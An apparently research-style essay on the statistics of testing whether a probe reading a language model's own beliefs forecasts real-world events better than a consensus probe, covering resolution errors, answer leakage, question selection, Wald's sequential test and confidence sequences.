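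Even if 0.999 is the true chance, the consensus candidate will win on average once more than about 0.8% of the answers are wrong, or 1.5% under the Brier score. Error rates like these are realistic. Bosse and colleagues checked 100 questions by hand and found that the automatic system had wrongly resolved two, one as yes and one as no. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1 to 5% for another automatic system and mention several mistaken or disputed resolutions on Polymarket.

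The repair is to make each candidate forecast the recorded answer instead of the true one. If the resolver gets an answer wrong with probability e in either direction, a question with probability p of yes has a probability of

e + (1 − 2e)p

of a recorded yes. This pulls every probability towards 50%. With e = 0.02, the candidates' 0.97 and 0.999 become 0.951 and 0.979, and a wrong resolution cancels about 29 right ones instead of 115. If 0.999 is right, the model-belief candidate again wins on average.

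Paleka and colleagues use the same expression to show that, without the correction, an honest forecaster could improve its expected log score by never going below 9% or above 91%. This assumes that 5% of resolutions are wrong and that true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An uncorrected test would therefore reward a probe for understating its certainty.

The correction removes the bias but doesn't recover the lost information. The table lists how many independent questions are needed to show that the model-belief candidate is better, assuming its probability is right.

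| Consensus and model-belief probabilities | No errors | 2% wrong | 5% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.75 | 206 | 229 | 270 |
| 0.97 and 0.999 | about 190 | about 1,000 | about 2,000 |

The second row comes from counting the no answers directly, because the usual formula is unreliable when almost every answer is yes. Errors at these rates matter little for uncertain questions. On near-certain ones, wrong noes soon outnumber correct ones, so the test has to detect a small difference using mostly wrong noes.

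The natural way to estimate e is to check a random sample of answers by hand. A fair rule for rechecking answers is to include every question on which the candidates differ by more than a set amount, whichever candidate the recorded answer favours. Rechecking only the answers that most lower the model-belief candidate's score would correct the errors that hurt it and leave the ones that helped it.

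### Errors that follow opinion

The correction assumes that errors are equally likely in both directions and unrelated to the forecasts. But some errors will follow what people believe, for instance when a resolver relies on news reports that repeat a common misconception. Where the consensus is wrong, these errors turn wins for the better candidate into losses, and none do the reverse.

Suppose the rival is right in 70% of disagreements, but the resolver records the consensus answer, right or wrong, in a random 30% of them and the correct answer in the rest. The rival then appears to be right in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of disagreements, so the consensus candidate looks slightly better. More questions would make this false result more convincing. If the candidates disagree on 3% of questions, the false answers would make up only about 0.6% of the whole set, and a check of 100 random questions would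 probably find none of them.

Using several resolvers helps only if they make different mistakes. Bosse and colleagues used three copies of Gemini 3 Pro, two with the same instructions and one with different ones. The two with the same instructions disagreed on 70 questions, while each disagreed with the third on 100 to 102. The copies tended to accept search-result snippets at face value, so a majority vote could repeat the same error. An agent built on a different model broke ties, but all three copies could still agree on a widely repeated mistake.

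ForecastBench's original rules score forecasts on unresolved market questions by their squared distance from the latest crowd forecast. Karger and colleagues argue that this is a good estimate because crowd forecasts move towards the truth as the resolution date approaches. But it would not work for comparing truth candidates. If the crowd's forecast still equals b, the consensus candidate gets a perfect score on every question, and the model-belief candidate trails by the mean squared gap even if all its probabilities are right.

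The best protection is to choose questions that a measurement or an official record will settle, leave out those without a final answer, and have someone who hasn't seen the forecasts resolve the rest. This rules out many scientific questions where the only available answer is current expert opinion, although a model's own view might be most useful there.

### Answers in the training data

If a model's training data include the outcome of an event, its probability for that event is partly based on the outcome itself. The consensus candidate's probability may be too, because informed people would now give the correct answer. Both candidates then give nearly the same probability, and the question provides almost no evidence for telling them apart. If this happens on half the questions, the test needs about twice as many questions.

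A less publicised outcome might affect only the model-belief candidate, which then gains a false edge. Suppose this candidate copies the consensus on 98% of the questions and has memorised the answers to the other 2%. If the consensus candidate's average Brier score is 0.12, the false edge is 0.0024, about as large as the genuine edge of 0.002 in the earlier example of 1,000 questions. The false edge might still suggest that the candidate tracks what the model has learned, but it isn't evidence that the candidate will be right on questions whose answers nobody has written down.

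In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured a false advantage of one model over another. On questions that resolved in the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2 had a Brier score of 0.136 and GPT-5.1 had 0.204. DeepSeek's training data ran to about the end of that quarter, while GPT-5.1's stopped in September. On questions whose answers neither model could have seen, DeepSeek scored 0.23 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.21, so DeepSeek was if anything the weaker forecaster.

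Telling a model to ignore later events doesn't solve the problem. Across nine models, an instruction to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed 48% of the gap between questions whose answers the models had probably seen and those whose answers they couldn't have seen. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions and 33% for politics and geopolitics. The models' written reasoning almost never mentioned later events, yet their forecasts still benefited from knowledge of them. A probe would probably be affected at least as much, because it is meant to find what a model represents as true regardless of what the model has been told to write.

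Using only questions that resolve after the training data end is safer, but the published cutoff date is only approximate. Paleka and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When the prompt gave the cutoff as November instead, the model correctly dated a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to 15 November. It may have guessed, since the press had discussed the visit in October. They suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or starting from the model's release date, since its weights normally don't change after that. The strictest method is to record both candidates' probabilities before the events happen and wait for the outcomes.

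### Backtesting with older models

Backtesting avoids the wait by using questions about events that have already resolved but happened after the model's training data end. Researchers can extract both candidates from an older model with public weights and score them on several years of later events in an afternoon. But the result applies to that model and may not hold for newer ones. An older model may encode too little information for its estimates to differ usefully from informed opinion, and its features may behave differently.

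In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) trained models for this kind of work on web text in chronological order, saving a version after each year's text from 2013 to 2024. These versions would suit the test over separate periods that Paleka and colleagues recommend, because each could forecast the year after its data ends. But the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, averaged 58.1% on seven tests of common sense and language comprehension, while Google's Gemma 3 scored 69.2% at the same size and 58.5% with 1 billion parameters. Kelly and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to scale, so larger training runs might narrow it.

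Even if a model hasn't seen the answers, the way researchers select questions can give them away. If they collect only questions that have resolved by today, a question such as "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" can be in the set only if the answer is yes. Paleka and colleagues found that the date of the test gave away the answers to at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset and 10% in another. Keeping the early yes answers and dropping the questions that are still open selects for yes outcomes, so it favours whichever candidate gives higher probabilities. Researchers can avoid this by keeping a question only if either answer could have been confirmed by now.

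Writing questions from old news articles creates a similar problem, because news reports mostly describe things that happened. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on one such dataset, which had four possible answers per question. The model chose correctly up to 80% of the time without any information about the events. A probe that picked up the same clues in the wording would seem to predict the events.

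### Leaks through search tools

Forecasting systems often search the web, and in a backtest they have to exclude anything published after the forecast date. Search engines' date filters don't exclude all of it. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, searched for material on 393 resolved Metaculus questions, with the filter set to the day each question opened. At least one page directly revealed the answer for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo.

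Some pages kept their old publication date after their owners updated them, including a missile launch database dated 2017 that listed launches up to 2023. Others had links to new articles beside old ones, or displayed the wrong date. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 and didn't mention a war, and that omission revealed an answer.

Nearly all the apparent benefit of searching came from these leaks. On 93 questions, the model gpt-oss-120b had a Brier score of 0.244 without any pages, 0.242 with pages without leaks and 0.108 with pages that leaked strongly. The exact figures are uncertain because the same model judged which pages leaked.

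Checking the model's reasoning afterwards removes much of the contamination. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, split each explanation into separate claims, estimated how much each claim affected the forecast, and looked up when it first became public. They used 827 questions that resolved after the training data of all three models ended. With date-filtered search, 17 to 19% of the reasoning, weighted by its effect on the forecast, still depended on later information. Discarding late claims and searching again reduced this to between 3 and 4%. The remaining contamination could still produce a false advantage as large as the real ones at issue here, and the method can't be used on a probe, which provides no written reasoning to check.

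A frozen archive is more reliable. Ye and colleagues stored about 18 million Reddit posts and comments with their exact creation times, and let the models use only those from before each question's cutoff. But they selected questions by outcome, which introduces a different bias. They kept a market only if an automatic check found that earlier posts in the archive strongly supported the answer that turned out to be right, which favours any candidate that follows public discussion. They then balanced the yes and no answers, although 83% of the original markets had resolved no.

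Comparing two probes doesn't require a search tool. Without one, both lack the same recent news, so the comparison stays fair.

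## Choosing questions by disagreement and testing as answers arrive

We can run both probes on a question before anyone knows the answer. If the two candidates give it the same probability, it can't affect the comparison, so we can drop it. This choice depends only on the forecasts, so it avoids the bias of choosing questions by their outcomes.

Suppose two candidates answer 10,000 open questions with only yes or no, and they disagree on 1% of them. We then only have to follow those 100 questions. Bosse and colleagues measured 13 minutes per answer for checking by hand, so resolving the 100 takes about 22 hours, compared with about 2,170 for all 10,000. To pass a sign test on the 100 disagreements, the rival must win at least 59. It has an 82% chance of doing so if it wins 63% of disagreements in the long run.

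Selection divides the number of resolutions by 1/f, here 100, but doesn't shrink the pool of questions. Finding 100 disagreements still takes 10,000 questions, and would take 100,000 if f were 0.1%. Running two probes on a short text takes little compute, so the hard part is getting enough distinct questions. The 1,499 questions that Bosse and colleagues generated from news articles would contain about 15 disagreements at f = 1%. That is enough to test a rival that wins 90% of them, which takes eight, but not one that wins 70%, which takes 37.

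### Keeping only the larger gaps

Candidates that give probabilities will rarely agree exactly, so we have to decide how small a gap between their probabilities is worth following. The evidence from a question grows with the square of this gap, so a minority of the questions provides most of the evidence.

The table assumes that the gaps follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a typical size of 0.05, and that the model-belief candidate is calibrated given both forecasts. It also takes v = 0.2 throughout. The counts are the numbers of questions needed to show that one candidate is better, calculated with the fixed-sample formula.

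| Questions kept | Share of the total squared gap | Resolutions needed | Pool needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 1,980 | 1,980 |
| Half with the largest gaps | 93% | 1,070 | 2,130 |
| Top quarter | 72% | 680 | 2,730 |
| Top tenth | 44% | 450 | 4,500 |
| Top hundredth | 8% | 230 | 23,400 |

Dropping the half of the questions with the smallest gaps between candidates loses almost no information. Keeping less than the top tenth further reduces the number of resolutions needed, but each reduction requires a much larger pool of questions. The best cutoff depends on whether writing a question or resolving it takes more work.

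If the test uses the log score, ranking questions by (p − b)²/(b(1 − b)) is better, because the same gap between p and b provides more evidence near 0 or 1. Wrong resolutions also distort the result most there, so those answers need especially careful checking.

### When the disagreement comes from the probe

Errors in the probes also create gaps, and even small error rates matter a great deal when real disagreements are rare.

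Suppose the model's own view differs from the consensus on 100 of the 10,000 questions and is right on 70 of them. Suppose also that the probe that reads this view gets it backwards on a random 1% of all the questions. This creates about 99 false disagreements, on questions where the model agrees with the consensus. If the consensus is right on 90% of those, the probe is right on only 10%. The two candidates now disagree on about 198 questions, and the model-belief candidate is right on about 79 of them, or 40%. The test would favour the consensus candidate even though the model's own view is right more often.

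Following all 10,000 questions wouldn't help, because the rest are ties. Ranking questions by the size of the gap can make things worse, since a question may rank highly only because an error pushed the two probabilities apart. If real differences and probe errors both follow bell curves, errors make up the same share of large gaps as of small ones. But if the probe makes occasional large errors, as a CCS probe might when its outputs are pushed towards 0 and 1, the largest gaps could be mostly error.

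One remedy is to train several versions of each probe on different data and take a majority vote. If three versions each independently got a random 1% of questions backwards, the vote would get only about 0.03% backwards. Versions that read the same activations probably share some errors, so the real improvement would be smaller. Another option is to choose the questions with one version and score the candidates with another, so that the errors that led to a question being chosen don't also affect its score.

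The selected questions may also be unusual. Disagreements could cluster in one subject or around one event, which would greatly reduce the effective number of questions. Some questions may be ambiguous, with the two probes' answers matching different readings, and resolvers are more likely to get those wrong too. The yes/no candidate that is more accurate on the disagreements is still more accurate on the whole pool, because the candidates tie on everything else, but the result may not generalize to other subjects. If 80 of the 100 disagreements are about commodity prices, a win for the model-belief candidate is weak evidence about which candidate to trust on biology questions.

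### Predictors trained to disagree

Machine learning researchers have used the same idea to choose between predictors with very few labels. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) considered training data that fit more than one rule. If every cow in a set of photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, a classifier can label them all correctly using either the animal or the background. One labelled picture of a cow in a desert is enough to tell which rule it learned.

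Their method trains a neural network with two or more output layers, called heads. Training fits every head to the labelled data and makes the heads' predictions on a second, unlabelled set as close to statistically independent as possible. Rewarding disagreement alone wouldn't work, because a head could use the same feature as another and reverse its answers. The method then ranks the unlabelled examples by the total distance between the heads' predictions, obtains labels for the top few, and keeps the head that gets the most of them right.

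In one test, the networks had to tell waterbirds from landbirds after training on pictures in which every waterbird was in front of water and every landbird was in front of land. The method did better with four labels than two ways of retraining a network did with 128. In another test, each picture combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a vehicle. One label was enough to find the better head when the method chose the example, and 32 were enough when examples were chosen at random. Lee and colleagues used 16 labels by default.

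These numbers are so low because the heads are very different from each other. When the researchers applied the same selection step to two networks trained independently on the bird pictures, accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background was 36%, compared with 82% for the heads trained to disagree. Careful selection helps little when all the options have learned nearly the same thing. Nearly independent heads also disagree on about half of the examples when both answers are equally common, so informative examples are plentiful, whereas truth candidates might disagree on only 1%. Each bird picture also has a definite right answer, while the better forecaster of an uncertain event can easily do worse on a single question.

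Lee and colleagues also derived a number of randomly chosen labels that is always enough:

m = 2(ln 2N − ln δ)/Δ²

Here N is the number of heads, δ is the chance of picking the wrong one, and Δ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the second best. If one of two heads is always right and the other is wrong 1% of the time, the formula gives about 88,000 labels for δ = 5%, while waiting for five disagreements takes about 500 questions. The formula's count is so much larger because it allows for noise in each head's score separately and assumes the worst about that noise. N appears only inside a logarithm, so going from two heads to 1,024 multiplies the count by 2.4, while halving Δ multiplies it by four.

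### Wald's running total

Answers arrive over weeks or months, and the result may be clear long before the last one. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) introduced the sequential probability ratio test, which can stop early in such cases.

The test keeps a running total of the evidence, starting at zero. After each answer, it adds the evidence from that question, with positive numbers favouring the model-belief candidate as before. The test stops and chooses the model-belief candidate if the total reaches an upper boundary, or the consensus candidate if it reaches a lower one. Otherwise it waits for another answer.

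Let α be the acceptable chance of choosing the model-belief candidate when the consensus candidate is right, and β the acceptable chance of the opposite mistake. Wald's boundaries, in bits, are

upper = log₂((1 − β)/α), lower = log₂(β/(1 − α))

With α = 5% and β = 20%, the boundaries are 4 bits and −2.25 bits. A total of 4 bits means that the answers so far were 16 times as probable under the model-belief candidate as under the consensus candidate. The test should reach this upper boundary 80% of the time if the model-belief candidate is right, so it will reach it a sixteenth as often, or 5% of the time, if the consensus candidate is right.

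The same numbers give the test's average length. The calculation is simpler in nats, which use natural logarithms (one nat is 1.44 bits) and put the boundaries at 2.77 and −1.56. If the model-belief candidate is right, the total when the test stops averages 0.8 × 2.77 − 0.2 × 1.56 = 1.91. The expected evidence per question is K nats, so the test takes about 1.9/K questions on average. If the consensus candidate is right, it takes about 1.3/K. A test with the same error rates but a preset number of questions takes about 3.1/K, which is the earlier formula for choosing between two candidates in different units.

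The table applies this to two cases. In the yes/no case, the test checks whether the rival wins 70% of disagreements or only half. In the other case, it checks whether the right probability on every question is 0.75 or 0.70.

| Comparison | Fixed number | Wald's test, if the rival is better | Wald's test, if it isn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival wins 70% of disagreements, or 50% | 37 | 23 | 15 |
| True chance is 0.75, or 0.70 | 500 | 310 | 210 |

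In the yes/no case, each win adds 0.49 bits and each loss subtracts 0.74. Nine wins or four losses in a row would end the test. The test needs 23 disagreements on average, which at f = 1% means a pool of about 2,300 questions instead of 3,700.

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with error rates at least as low needs fewer observations on average than the sequential probability ratio test, whichever hypothesis is true. Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026), in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, calculated the average saving in observations over a fixed sample when each observation provides little evidence. If the two error rates are equal, the saving is always between 36% and 75%. At error rates of 5% it is 51%, and at 0.1% it is 64%. Even a 70% saving requires error rates of about two in ten million, so the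 upper limit is mostly theoretical. With unequal error rates, the saving under the less favourable hypothesis can be much smaller, and for some very small error rates it almost disappears. For the error rates of 5% and 20% used here, the saving is 38% if the model-belief candidate is right and 57% if the consensus candidate is.

These are averages, and a single test can take many more questions. Anyone with a limited supply should decide in advance what to conclude if the questions run out before the total reaches a boundary.

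Wald's boundaries are also slightly inaccurate, because the total usually jumps past a boundary rather than landing on it. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) traces the inaccuracy in the error rates to this overshoot. Suppose either the rival or the consensus candidate wins 70% of the disagreements, and we want to know which. Each disagreement then moves the total by 1.22 bits, so the total passes 4 bits only when the rival is four wins ahead, at 4.9 bits. It passes −2.25 bits when the rival is two behind. The actual error rates are 2.8% and 18%, and if the rival is better, the test takes 7.3 disagreements on average, compared with 5.6 from the formula.

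In that case the overshoot only makes the test a little more cautious than intended. Overshoot is a bigger worry when one answer carries a lot of evidence. In the earlier example with forecasts of 0.97 and 0.999, a single "no" subtracts 4.9 bits, enough to take the total from +2.5 to below the lower boundary, so one wrongly resolved question could end the test.

The most serious limitation is that the test always ends by accepting one of its two hypotheses, even if neither is true. If the truth is halfway between 0.70 and 0.75, the total drifts up and down until it reaches a boundary, which takes about 340 questions on average. The test then accepts the model-belief candidate 36% of the time. The fixed-sample test for choosing between two candidates has the same problem.

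### The order in which answers arrive

Testing as the answers come in can favour yes outcomes, just as a backtest does if it includes only questions that have already resolved. A question such as "Will the minister resign before the end of the year?" can resolve yes on any day, but it can resolve no only at the end of December. If every question has this form, all the answers known by July will be yes, and Wald's test might well stop then.

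The solution is to add a question to the total only on its closing date, even if the answer is known earlier. Questions that close on the same day should be added as a group, and so should questions that depend on the same event, with an allowance for their correlation.

### Why repeated looks at a p-value mislead

The chance of a false alarm is much higher than 5% if you run an ordinary significance test every few weeks as answers arrive, as many people would, and stop as soon as the p-value falls below 5%.

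Each look has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one grows with every look. The chances don't simply add up, because the looks share most of their data. With a two-sided test and equally spaced looks, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 8% after two looks, 14% after five and 19% after ten. With no limit on the number of looks, it approaches 100%, because a lead that changes at random will eventually exceed two standard errors.

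A running likelihood ratio doesn't have this problem, because the earlier limit on evidence for the wrong candidate still holds when the ratio is checked repeatedly. By Ville's inequality, if the consensus candidate's probabilities are right, the ratio in favour of a rival has at most a 1/20 chance of ever reaching 20 (4.32 bits), however long the test runs.

### Intervals that can be checked at any time

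Choe and Ramdas's method for comparing baseball forecasts is also based on Ville's inequality. They ask which forecaster has the better average score, so unlike Wald's test, their method doesn't assume that either is right.

It produces a confidence sequence, a series of intervals for the average score difference, with a new interval after each question. An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true average difference at one sample size chosen in advance. In a 95% confidence sequence, the chance is 95% that every interval contains the true average difference over the questions asked by then. We can therefore check the interval after every answer and stop as soon as it excludes zero.

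To build the sequence, Choe and Ramdas construct a quantity that resembles a gambler's winnings. It grows quickly if the measured average drifts far from the true one, but it can't grow on average. Ville's inequality implies that it will probably never become large, so the measured average probably never drifts far. They simulated 10,000 yes/no events whose chances changed abruptly and checked ordinary 95% intervals continuously. The share of runs in which an ordinary interval had missed the true difference at some point rose well above 5% and kept rising, while none of their own intervals missed.

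Intervals that remain valid when checked as answers arrive are wider than ordinary ones. For the simplest version of Choe and Ramdas's method, the formula in their paper implies intervals about 1.55 times as wide at the sample size they are tuned for, and somewhat more than that at other sizes. Matching the ordinary width would therefore take about 2.4 times as many questions. That version also treats every difference in Brier score as if it could be as large as 1, which would make the intervals far too wide to separate two candidates that are 0.05 apart, since their actual score differences vary by only about 0.05. Choe and Ramdas's main version estimates the variation from the score differences as they arrive.

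If one candidate gives 0.70 and the other gives 0.75, and 0.75 is correct, it would take roughly 2,800 questions under ideal conditions to have at least an even chance of excluding zero. A fixed two-sided test needs about 2,360 for 80% power. Both numbers are far above the 310 for Wald's test, mainly because the first two methods allow for the possibility that the candidates are equally good.

At the end of the baseball comparison, the 95% interval for the betting odds' lead over FiveThirtyEight was 0.0006 to 0.0027 in average Brier score. Choe and Ramdas also report an e-value of 2,979, which is strong evidence that the odds were better, even though the difference was very small. It means that a gambler betting against the claim that FiveThirtyEight was at least as good on average would have multiplied their initial stake by 2,979, using bets that wouldn't be expected to make money if the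 claim were true.

They also compared ways of correcting rain forecasts at four European locations between 2007 and 2017. For Brussels, one method was clearly better than another by 2012. Its lead was no longer clear from late 2012 to late 2015, then became clear again in 2016. A confidence sequence can change in this way because it tracks an average over a growing set of events, and one method may do better in some years than in others. Stopping at the first clear result would have given the right answer for the period up to then, but no guarantee about later years.

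The method doesn't require independent questions, but having many questions depend on one election is still a problem. The average it tracks takes the actual result as given, so a lucky guess about the winner still counts as an advantage.

Choe and Ramdas mention two other limits. Their main results require a score with a known maximum, such as the Brier score. The log score has no such maximum, although a rescaled version works for yes/no events. Their basic method is also meant for forecasts made just before each answer. When people forecast long in advance, later news changes an event's chances before it resolves, and the average that matters is based on what was known at the time of the forecast. Choe and Ramdas have ways to test this average, but they call building a confidence sequence for it a challenging problem. Recording both candidates' probabilities months ahead is the best protection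 against leaked answers, but it creates this harder problem unless the questions are independent.

### More than two candidates

Burns expected a search to leave a few bits undecided, perhaps as many as ten, which would leave 1,024 candidates. If all N candidates start out equally probable and the rivals are all equally far behind, the leading candidate reaches a probability of 95% when its likelihood ratio over each rival is 19(N − 1). The last column gives the average number of questions this takes if the right candidate always gives the true probability, 0.75, and every rival gives 0.70.

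| Candidates | Evidence needed against each rival (bits) | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 | 480 |
| 8 | 7.1 | 790 |
| 1,024 | 14.2 | 1,600 |

With 512 times as many candidates, the test needs only 3.4 times as many questions, because each answer is evidence about all the rivals at once. The threshold is higher because more rivals could pull ahead by luck. If the right candidate gives the true chances, any given rival has at most a 1 in 19,437 chance of ever leading it by 14.2 bits, so the chance that at least one of the 1,023 rivals does so is at most about 5%.

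In practice, the rivals won't all be equally close. Suppose 1,022 of them give 0.55 and one gives 0.70. Each distant rival falls behind by 0.12 bits per question and is 14.2 bits behind after about 115 questions. By then the close rival is only about one bit behind. Ruling it out takes about 480 questions in total, the same as if there had been only two candidates. The number of questions needed therefore depends mostly on how close the nearest rival is.

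At the beginning, the best questions are those that split the candidates evenly. Once most candidates are far behind, their disagreements no longer matter, and it is better to look for questions on which the remaining leaders differ. Two nearly identical leaders rarely disagree, so finding those questions still requires a large pool.

### The winner of a large field

Scoring every candidate on the same hundred questions and taking the one with the best score can work badly, though it is simpler, as Aldous (2021) showed in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*. He simulated a tournament with 300 forecasters and 100 questions whose true chances ranged from 0.05 to 0.95. Each forecaster gave the true chance plus or minus a fixed error, with the sign chosen at random for each question. The errors ranged from zero for the best forecaster to nearly 0.3 for the worst.

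The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate forecaster, and the very best forecasters never won. But when only two people competed, a forecaster with no error beat one with an error of 0.1 in 87% of tournaments.

The best forecasters give nearly the same probabilities, so they get nearly the same score. Those with errors of around 0.1 do slightly worse on average, but their scores vary more. In Aldous's example, which is much like MacKay's, a forecaster who is always off by 0.10 on 100 events with a true chance of 0.50 has about a 15% chance of beating a perfect forecaster. Among a hundred such forecasters, some will almost certainly beat the perfect one by luck.

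The effect is weaker when no forecaster is close to perfect. When Aldous gave the forecasters errors between 0.15 and 0.45, the more accurate ones won more often, though still less often than one might expect. He also notes that his forecasters make independent errors, while real ones share evidence and tend to err in the same direction. Features inside one model have even more in common, so a contest between a few distinct truth candidates may depend less on chance than his simulated contest.

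But a large collection of noisy probes for the same feature would closely resemble his 300 forecasters. Training several hundred probes and keeping the one that scores best on a hundred questions would tend to select a lucky probe over an accurate one. Averaging the probes is safer because it cancels the independent part of their errors.

Requiring a lead also protects against this. With 300 candidates, the rule above declares a winner only if one candidate is about 12.5 bits ahead of every rival. In Aldous's tournament, where the best few forecasters are almost identical, 100 questions would nearly always be too few for the rule to declare a winner.
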